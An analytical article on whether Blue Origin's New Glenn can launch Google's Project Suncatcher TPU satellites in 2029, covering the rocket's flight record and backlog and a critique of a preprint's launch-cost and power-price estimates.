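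For the middle estimate at full performance, mass and volume both limit the launch to seven satellites. At lower performance, mass is the tighter limit, so four to seven seems the most likely maximum. Volume would matter more for a light satellite with bulky rigid panels. The load's shape could also be a problem, because a folded wing 6 meters wide barely fits across the fairing. Standing the wings upright would put the satellites in two tiers, with the upper tier reaching slightly into the fairing's taper.

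Seven satellites would carry 448 TPUs and four would carry 256. Google may also launch fewer satellites than would fit on the rocket, since a first batch of large satellites is expensive to build and a single launch failure could destroy them all.

### Three flights and an explosion

New Glenn has flown three times, and two of the flights succeeded.

| Date | Payload | Outcome | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
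| 16 January 2025 | Prototype of Blue Ring, Blue Origin's own spacecraft | Reached its planned orbit | Lost during descent |
| 13 November 2025 | ESCAPADE, two NASA probes bound for Mars | Success | Landed |
| 19 April 2026 | BlueBird 7, a 6.1-ton communications satellite | Failure: orbit too low to use | Landed after its second flight |
| 28 May 2026 | None, engine test on the pad | Rocket exploded | Destroyed |

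New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight but did not land its booster (Dunn, 2025, *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin finally launches massive New Glenn rocket*). This was a good result for a new rocket. After the second flight, Space Systems Command, the Space Force unit that buys military launches, continued certifying New Glenn for national security missions.

The April failure matters more to Google than the lost booster. Blue Origin's early data showed that one of the second stage's two engines underperformed on its second burn. This left the satellite in an orbit that dipped to 265 km instead of staying at 460 km, and its operator had to abandon it. The Suncatcher satellites will probably depend on a similar burn, because a rocket usually reaches a 650 km orbit by coasting to that height and firing again to make the orbit circular. A satellite with ion thrusters could correct a small shortfall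 over several months, but at 265 km large solar panels would create a lot of drag, and the orbit might decay first.

The Federal Aviation Administration cleared New Glenn to fly again on 22 May. Six days later, the next rocket exploded during a hot-fire test, in which engineers run the engines while clamps hold the rocket down. Nobody was hurt, and the 48 Amazon satellites the rocket was due to launch were not on board. The explosion badly damaged Launch Complex 36, Blue Origin's only working pad for New Glenn.

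At the end of June, chief executive Dave Limp presented a redesigned pad, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026). Blue Origin previously assembled the whole rocket lying flat and then raised it, but the new pad combines horizontal and vertical assembly. By late October the company had rebuilt the tower and was aiming to fly in November, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026).

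Blue Origin later moved that date to January 2027. Washenko (2026), in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*, described the repairs as slow, and EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) noted that the new target was later than the company's public goal of flying by the end of the year. In late November, Galluccio (2026), in *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027*, gave the earliest date as 22 January 2027. New Glenn was therefore still grounded in early December. Some people in the industry had expected repairs to take more than a year, but a January flight would come less than eight months after the explosion.

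Three flights are too few to establish a success rate. A common rule of thumb for short records adds one success and one failure to the tally, which gives New Glenn a 60% chance of success on its next flight. With 14 more flights before Google's launch, the rule would give 89% if all of them succeeded and 84% if one failed. The estimate for 2029 will therefore depend mostly on flights New Glenn has not yet made, and Google can watch those flights before handing over its satellites.

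### The queue for early 2029

Google's lead time looks reasonable. It signed between 25 and 29 months before launch, and according to Blue Origin's guide, customers typically sign about 24 months before. The backlog is a bigger problem. Public lists show 14 New Glenn launches planned for 2027 and 2028, including Moon landers for NASA, Amazon's satellites and military missions. If all 14 fly before Google's, starting on 22 January 2027, Blue Origin will have to launch every 57 days on average to launch Google's satellites by the end of March 2029. Its first three flights were 229 days apart on average.

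According to the guide, one pad can support 12 launches a year, which would be more than enough. Moon landers are often late, and Google could fly ahead of them if its satellites were ready. But Blue Origin has a history of setting optimistic dates. In 2016 it expected New Glenn to first fly no earlier than 2020, but it flew in 2025. The planned November 2026 return to flight slipped by about two months within a few weeks. A launch in the first quarter of 2029 is possible, but later in 2029 looks more likely even if Google finishes the satellites on time.

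Amazon has ordered 120 launches starting in 2029, enough to fill one pad's schedule for ten years at 12 launches a year. The order gives Blue Origin a strong reason to build more rockets and pads, which should eventually make launches more frequent and cheaper for all customers. In early 2029, though, Amazon's first flights could compete with Google's for boosters, crews and pad time.

Blue Origin is also developing a larger New Glenn, called the 9×4 for the number of engines on its two stages; the present rocket is the 7×2. The company announced in November 2025 that the 9×4 would lift more than 70 tons to low Earth orbit and have a fairing 8.7 meters wide. If it loses the same share of its capacity in a sun-synchronous orbit, it could carry about 12 of the 4-ton satellites. The 9×4 has not flown, and the pad it will use, the second at Launch Complex 36, is still under construction. If Amazon's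 order moves mostly to that rocket and pad, more 7×2 launches will be available to other customers.

No published account of Google's contract names a version. Beals wrote only of a "heavy-lift launch", and Jewett (2026) used the same term in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*. Blue Origin calls the 9×4 "super heavy-lift", so the wording is weak evidence for the 7×2. The schedule also suggests the 7×2, since a satellite that needed the 9×4's larger fairing could not fly until the 9×4 did. Google could also design for the 7×2 and move to the 9×4 later if it wanted to add satellites.

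### How the preprint gets to $200 per kilogram

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their cost argument on the past prices of SpaceX, the largest launch company. SpaceX's price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram on the small Falcon 1 to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy, by which point the company had launched about 400 tons. They interpret this as a learning curve, on which the price falls by about 20% each time the total launched mass doubles. Solar panel prices have followed a similar curve for more than 40 years.

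Cutting the price from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram takes 9.85 such doublings, because 0.8 raised to the power of 9.85 is one ninth. Starting from 400 tons, that means launching about 370,000 tons more. SpaceX's Starship, a much larger rocket designed for full reuse, would carry 200 tons per flight, so this would take about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. On that basis, the preprint projects $200 per kilogram by about 2035. It still projects about $300 if 72% less mass is launched.

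The result depends heavily on the learning rate. According to the preprint, reasonable choices of data give rates between 18% and 24%. At 24%, SpaceX would need to launch about 100,000 tons to reach $200, or 51 Starship flights a year. At 18%, it would need to launch about 860,000 tons, or 430 flights a year.

Recent prices also don't fit the curve. Since Falcon Heavy's debut in 2018, SpaceX has launched very roughly 6,000 tons, mostly its own Starlink satellites. That is about four doublings, which should have cut the price to around $740 per kilogram, but the preprint gives Falcon 9's current price as $3,600. One explanation is that SpaceX's costs have fallen but its prices have not, because it has had little competition. At a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate in the preprint, a $3,600 price would mean a cost of about $900, fairly close to the curve. If so, cheap launches depend on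 competition as well as volume, and the preprint names Blue Origin among the companies that could push prices down.

The preprint's second method adds up the cost of a Starship flight. A launch would cost about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX used each part only once, $60 or less with ten uses, and $15 or less with a hundred. Propellant sets a minimum of about $8. Even with a 75% margin on the $60 cost, the price would stay below $250. This method avoids the doubtful curve but relies on SpaceX's targets for a new rocket and on refurbishment costs borrowed from Falcon 9. Raising refurbishment from 1% to 15% of the vehicle's cost increases the hundred-use figure from $15 to $38, so the conclusion depends much more on whether SpaceX can reuse the whole rocket than on the cost of servicing it.

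The argument is partly circular, as the preprint acknowledges. Prices are unlikely to fall that far without demand from huge new constellations. Computing satellites could provide some of that demand, but they make economic sense only after prices fall. If prices followed the 20% curve all the way down, customers would pay about $110 billion in total to launch the 370,000 tons. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent around $90 billion on capital investments in 2025 alone. The AI industry could pay for the launches if it were confident enough that prices would fall, but few companies would want to buy the early, expensive ones.

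### The same sum for New Glenn

To compare space with the ground, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate a launched power price:

launched power price = (price per kilogram × satellite mass) / (power × years of life)

At $200 per kilogram, launching a 575 kg, 28 kW Starlink v2 mini that lasts five years costs about $810 per kilowatt per year. Electricity for a US data center costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year, based on prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour plus 9% to 40% for cooling and other overheads.

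Reported prices for a New Glenn launch run from $68 million to $110 million. With a full load of 45 tons, that is about $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram, below the preprint's Falcon 9 price. But the 2029 flight cannot carry 45 tons to sun-synchronous orbit, and a rack-scale satellite probably weighs about 40 kg per kilowatt, twice the v2 mini's figure. The table shows the effect of both differences.

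| Case | Launch price per kg | Satellite mass per kW | Launched power price per kW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint's target | $200 | 20.5 kg | $810 |
| Preprint's current Falcon 9 price | $3,600 | 20.5 kg | $14,700 |
| New Glenn with a full 45 tons | $1,500–2,400 | 20.5 kg | $6,000–10,000 |
| New Glenn with seven rack-scale satellites | $2,400–3,900 | 40 kg | $19,000–31,000 |
| New Glenn with four rack-scale satellites | $4,300–6,900 | 40 kg | $34,000–55,000 |

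The last two rows are the best guide to the 2029 mission, and their lowest figure is more than six times the highest electricity price in the preprint's range. For 4-ton satellites, a launch price of $200 per kilogram would give $1,600 per kilowatt per year, which is within the range for power on the ground. Matching the preprint's $810 per kilowatt per year would require a launch price of about $100 per kilogram.

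The reported launch prices are uncertain. NASA paid about $20 million to launch ESCAPADE on New Glenn's second flight, presumably a discount for accepting the risk of a new rocket. The US military expects to pay about $2.4 billion for seven launches, or about $340 million each, though military launches have extra requirements. Google's price is probably between these two.

New Glenn is also unlikely to reach $200 per kilogram in its present form. At that price, a launch carrying 45 tons would sell for $9 million, which would have to cover a new second stage with two hydrogen engines each time. Blue Origin worked on a reusable second stage but reportedly shelved the project. So the 2029 flight can test Google's satellites, but making them affordable would require a different rocket.

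The flight could still be worth buying. At $110 million, it would cost less than half of Alphabet's average daily capital spending in 2025. Google wants to learn about cooling, failures and construction, and it can learn most of this as well from seven satellites as from seven thousand. It needs that information before launch prices fall if it is to be ready when they do, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite long lead times as a reason to start early. Google does not expect savings by 2029, so a high cost per kilowatt that year would not count against the plan.

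### What the power price leaves out

The launched power price is not directly comparable to the price of electricity on the ground, which includes the cost of building the power plant. The launched power price includes the cost of carrying solar panels into orbit but not the cost of making them. At the $10 to $30 per watt that Gaalema and colleagues estimated for Starlink's silicon panels, the 127 kW needed for one rack would cost $1.3 million to $3.8 million. Over five years that is $2,500 to $7,600 per kilowatt per year, so the panels alone could cost more than electricity on the ground even if the launch were free.

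The preprint acknowledges that its analysis is not a comprehensive feasibility study and that a strict comparison would need better estimates of satellite costs. The analysis also leaves out the data center's building, which a satellite replaces along with the power supply.

Including the cost of the building on the ground helps the case for orbit, but not enough. Suppose a company on the ground pays $3,000 per kilowatt per year for power, the top of the preprint's range, and another $1,000 for the building and cooling plant. Over five years, 100 kW would cost it $2 million. Launching a 4-ton satellite at $200 per kilogram would use $0.8 million of that, leaving $1.2 million, or $300 per kilogram, to build the satellite without its chips. Even airliners cost around $1,000 per kilogram. At a site with cheap electricity, power, building and cooling together would cost less than the launch alone.

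The best argument that satellites could become cheaper is that they cost so much today because companies make them in small numbers. Ground solar panels sell for well under a dollar per watt, so the high price of space panels comes mostly from light structures, testing and low volume. Lighter designs would reduce both material and launch costs. At the 9.4 kg per kilowatt that Gaalema and colleagues calculated for their integrated panels, a launch price of $200 per kilogram would add only about $380 per kilowatt per year. Mass production could plausibly bring such savings over a decade or two, but the case for orbit then depends on satellite costs falling about as dramatically as launch costs, and the preprint gives a learning curve only for launches.

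The preprint leaves out chips because both kinds of data center need them, which is fair only if the chips do the same amount of work in both places. A satellite would lose about 4% of its computing time if it paused for eclipses, and another 7% on average over five years if 3% of its chips failed each year without repair. If chips and servers cost $20,000 per kilowatt, or $4,000 per kilowatt per year, losing 11% of their work wastes about $440 per kilowatt per year, more than half of the preprint's launched power price.

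Replacement is also more expensive in orbit. On the ground, the owner can replace obsolete chips and keep the same building and power supply, but a satellite's panels, radiators and thrusters go out of service along with its chips, and the new ones need another launch. The preprint's five-year life partly accounts for this expense, because it spreads the launch cost over a short period. If newer chips made a satellite uneconomic after three years, the $810 would rise to about $1,350. But an old satellite has no electricity bill, so its owner could keep running it on less valuable work until the hardware failed, whereas an inefficient chip on the ground wastes power that a better one could use.

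The price of electricity may also be the wrong comparison if power is scarce on the ground. A company that cannot get a grid connection for several years might pay far more than $3,000 per kilowatt per year to run its chips sooner. That would strengthen the case for orbit only if companies could build and launch satellites faster than they could build power plants, and New Glenn's present schedule gives little reason to expect that.
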